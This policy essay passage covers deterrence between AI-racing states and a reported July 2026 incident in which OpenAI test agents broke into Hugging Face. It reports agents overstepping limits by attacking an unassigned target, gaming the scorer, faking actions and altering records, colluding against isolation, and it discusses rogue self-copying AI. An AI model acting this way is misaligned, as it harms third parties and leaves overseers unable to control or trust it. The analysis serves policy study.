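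Defences therefore affect what kind of sabotage remains possible. If frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert interference, MAIM would depend on threats of missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. Leaving models easy to steal would be a poor way to avoid this, because theft could spread the abilities that MAIM is meant to contain. States that want mutual restraint would do better to rely on inspections than on weak security in each other's projects.

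Attribution matters even if MAIM can stop a project without it. Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work with the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, list the loss of confident attribution among the ways that advanced AI could cause deterrence to fail in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025). If a government blamed the wrong country for sabotaging its data centre, its response could start a war, even though the sabotage was meant to prevent one.

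### When reassurance works better than threats

Threats can deter an attacker who acts for gain, because the penalty can outweigh the gain. A state that sabotages a rival's AI may instead fear what the rival will do with it, and a threat from the rival could increase that fear.

Let f be a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will use advanced AI to dominate it, and D the damage this would cause. If sabotage would reduce the danger by a fraction s and the expected cost of sabotage is E, the state attacks when

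fsD > E

Suppose D is $10 trillion, s is 30%, E is $150 billion, and the state thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival will try to dominate it. Sabotage then prevents an expected loss of $240 billion, so the state attacks. If the rival can lower the state's estimate to 4%, the benefit of sabotage falls to $120 billion and the state holds back. The rival could instead use threats to raise the expected cost of sabotage above $240 billion. But if those threats also raised the state's estimate from 8% to 12%, the cost would have to exceed $360 billion to deter it.

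Reassurance has this effect only if the other side believes it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. They could also use new AI abilities with restraint. He admits that promises alone would achieve little because the two governments distrust each other. Letting the other side inspect data centres would be better evidence, though inspectors who can see enough to verify a promise might also learn valuable secrets.

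Mazarr expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, which would give states time to adjust and make a sudden loss of power less likely. His strategy therefore combines reassurance with good intelligence, continued investment in AI, and resilience. A country would disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, keep spare capacity, and make sure it could retaliate after an attack. He thinks this is closer than MAIM to what kept the nuclear peace, because the superpowers relied on being able to survive a first strike rather than on constantly threatening one.

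*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. Its aim is for the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without depending on winning the race or slowing it down. Resilience is useful whether a rival acts from greed or fear, since neither kind of attacker gains much from an attack that causes little delay. It also gives the victim time to find out what happened before retaliating.

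Reassurance is weakest if AI advances suddenly. A state that expected its rival to gain permanent military superiority within months would have little reason to trust an old promise or wait for an inspection. Reassurance is therefore most useful early, while a state can still check whether its rival is keeping its promises and change course if it isn't.

Deterring theft requires a different mix of measures. A promise not to use AI aggressively may calm a frightened government, but it doesn't make a stolen model less useful to that government's spies or companies. Reassurance can discourage theft only when fear of falling behind is a large part of the motive. When a state wants the model because it is useful, the developer still has to make it hard to steal.

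## When the attacker is an AI agent

Threats and reassurance both aim to influence someone who decides whether to attack. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had given them other targets, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack lasted from 11 July to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the intruders. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The attribution therefore came from the agents' operator, and an operator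 with something to hide might not have disclosed it.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study its records for six days. Two came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions and found that the intruders had opened five customer datasets.

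Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked a company mainly to find out how an automated scorer would mark them. At first they had seemed to be looking for the answers to their test (Fortune, 2026). Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They had already worked out the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to disqualify any agent that had not obtained its answer in the intended way. OpenAI had apparently never set up that check.

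This is the best available account of the motive, but the reviewers had to leave much of the reading to AI models that often made mistakes, and they could not run the main model involved. An agent had faked actions in about 7% of the records they evaluated, though only in small tests.

Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar cases, which the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) summarises. Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. Meta blamed a misconfigured test after one of its models went online and hacked another company. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

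### The agent's side of the calculation

The attacker's calculation still applies to an agent, but its terms mean something different. In July, the prize was a passing mark. The cost was close to zero, because OpenAI paid for the computing and an agent with an impossible task had no better use for its time. The agents raised their chance of success by sharing discoveries, each of which could help hundreds of others.

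The threat of prison doesn't deter an AI agent, but these agents took great care to avoid being disqualified, and some warned newcomers not to look at the answers. A developer could therefore try to deter agents by deducting points for leaving the test, but they might learn to hide it instead. At least 20% of the agents in the review showed a clear interest in altering their own records, and in the cases the reviewers saw, they aimed to fool the scorer rather than people.

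Threatening to shut an agent down may not deter it either if it is willing to sacrifice its own result to help other agents. Some of the July agents expected to fail because they had already seen the answers. Other agents recruited them for experiments that were likely to end their runs, and some of them agreed.

### Who is liable, and for what

The operator of an agent can be fined, sued or barred from some kinds of work. It gains nothing from an accidental attack, but it does save money by taking fewer precautions. If a precaution costs B and lowers the chance of an attack by d, the threat of punishment makes it worthwhile when

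d × qrS > B

Suppose stricter isolation costs a developer $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 2%. If investigators always identify the developer and a penalty follows half the time, the penalty has to exceed $500 million before the isolation pays for itself.

How often a penalty follows depends on what the accuser has to prove, and criminal cases are the hardest to prove. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes people who enter computers intentionally, and nobody has shown that OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the CFAA, the consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade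 Commission (FTC) or a new federal law.

To win a civil negligence claim, the accuser has to show that the company was careless and should have foreseen the harm, but not that it intended the harm. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares such a developer to the owner of a tiger who leaves the cage unlocked. There is evidence for this view in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the company missed several warning signs before the attack.

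Senator Josh Hawley says OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving but let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that the outside review did not examine when OpenAI learned of the misbehavior.

Liability that depends on what a company knew gives it a reason not to look closely, as fines for stolen weights do. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told California's investigators about more than 80, according to the state's complaint. Strict liability, under which the operator pays for the damage however careful it was, would remove the advantage of not knowing. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested something close to this for cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. But under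 strict liability, an operator would still pay very little for a near miss, and the known damage at Hugging Face was small.

OpenAI built and ran the July agents, so there was only one company to blame. Liability is harder to assign when a customer runs the agent or a criminal has modified an open model. Patel thinks someone who built a model lawfully should not be punished for what a criminal later did with it.

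### The consequences so far

Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power for research on defences, along with complete records of what the agents did (Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). He said that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire to fight long court battles with the largest AI developers (Russian news report, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026). Many victims of a frontier developer would be in the same position, so deterrence by lawsuit depends largely on governments and non-profits.

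A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, and Alabama then issued a subpoena in August. Hawley opened an investigation on 9 September and asked for documents by 1 October. On 29 September, a non-profit law group sued OpenAI over the attack (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The next day, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and two weeks later it sent its first two formal demands for documents. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* (Tom's Hardware).

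California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. The complaint also says that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant per violation (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

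The size of the fine would depend on how the court counts violations. These totals assume that both of the named OpenAI organisations pay:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Total fine |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each recorded action in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |

A court could also count misleading statements to customers, which might produce a much larger number. But even $88 million is far below the $500 million that would justify stricter isolation in the example.

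Delays may deter developers more than fines. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in September after another agent got around its safeguards, and that it postponed its newest model over safety concerns. If each serious incident led to a pause that cost the developer $400 million, the isolation in the example would save an average of $32 million a year, more than its $20 million cost, even without a fine. The court orders that California and Florida want could have a similar effect.

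As of mid-November 2026, no fine, settlement or criminal charge over the attack had become public, and no court had ruled on California's claims.

### Can anyone deter an AI outside human control?

Fines and court orders work only while someone controls the agent. Generous and colleagues argue that deterrence might make no sense against a powerful AI that has escaped human control. Such an AI may not respond to the prospect of punishment as people do. If it could also copy itself and obtain its own computing power and energy, then sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might have little effect on it.

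The first half of this argument is weaker than the second, because Generous and colleagues imagine an AI that tries to preserve itself, and such an AI would have something to lose. The main difficulty is carrying out the threat, since deleting one copy would hardly punish an AI that has a thousand others running.

The July agents, by contrast, depended on OpenAI's computers, and their activity at Hugging Face fell sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July. Cutting off computing power should stop agents like these, whether or not a threat would deter them.

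Generous and colleagues consider an uncontrollable AI unlikely in the near term but want governments to prepare for one. They recommend studying rogue AI on an isolated machine and training special response teams. They also want developers to stop training models on public discussions of how to detect malicious AI, a practice they compare to giving war plans to an enemy.

Lohn points out that if defenders have captured the attacking agent, or have a similar one, they can repeatedly test how it responds to particular defences and threats. They can't do this with human attackers. But Lohn warns that such tests may be of little use if the attacker can update the agent or its instructions.

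Tests can also miss rare behaviour. A copy that refuses to attack in all 1,000 trials could still have a true attack rate as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. Among 50,000 agents, a rate of 0.3% would mean 150 attackers, and a few could be enough to draw in the others. Tests of a single copy would miss this kind of influence. Once the attack began, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours joined it.

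### Accidents as a cover for deliberate attacks

A state or criminal might try to pass off a deliberate attack as an agent's accident. This excuse is becoming more believable as real accidents accumulate, and it could lead to a milder response. Delangue said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and the FBI director wants to focus on people who meant to commit a crime.

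The drawback is that the attacker has to admit the agent was its own. This makes the excuse useless to an anonymous gang, which also has no legitimate tests to blame for the attack. It suits a company or state agency that develops AI and expects investigators to identify it anyway. If the invented state service claimed an accident, its chance of being identified would rise from 80% to 100%. If the claim also cut its chance of being punished once identified from 30% to 10%, the expected penalty would still fall from $120 million to $50 million.

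An attacker could also take over someone else's agent and use it as an unwitting proxy, which Lohn expects to happen. The agent's operator would then sincerely report an accident, and investigators might stop looking for anyone else.

To test an operator's claim that an attack was an accident, investigators need to know what instructions the agent received, what it took, and whether anyone at the operator used the stolen files. They should also run the same model with the same instructions to see whether it attacks again. METR wants outside experts to have this kind of access after serious incidents. If an operator shares only its own written records, it could have edited them, and the July agents showed that such records can be false even when the operator is honest.

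A refusal to cooperate with investigators is also evidence that an attack was deliberate, but it is stronger evidence against a company than against a state. Suppose one in five claimed accidents is deliberate, and guilty operators open their systems to investigators 20% of the time. If innocent companies do so 90% of the time, a company's refusal raises the probability that it attacked on purpose from 20% to 67%. An innocent intelligence agency might agree only 30% of the time because it has secrets to protect, so an agency's refusal would raise the probability only from 20% to 22%.

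An operator may claim that its agent's attack was an accident. Governments can make this excuse less useful by demanding the same compensation for an accident as for a deliberate attack, and adding a further penalty if they can prove intent. They could also insist that the operator delete whatever its agent took, though the victim couldn't verify the deletion.
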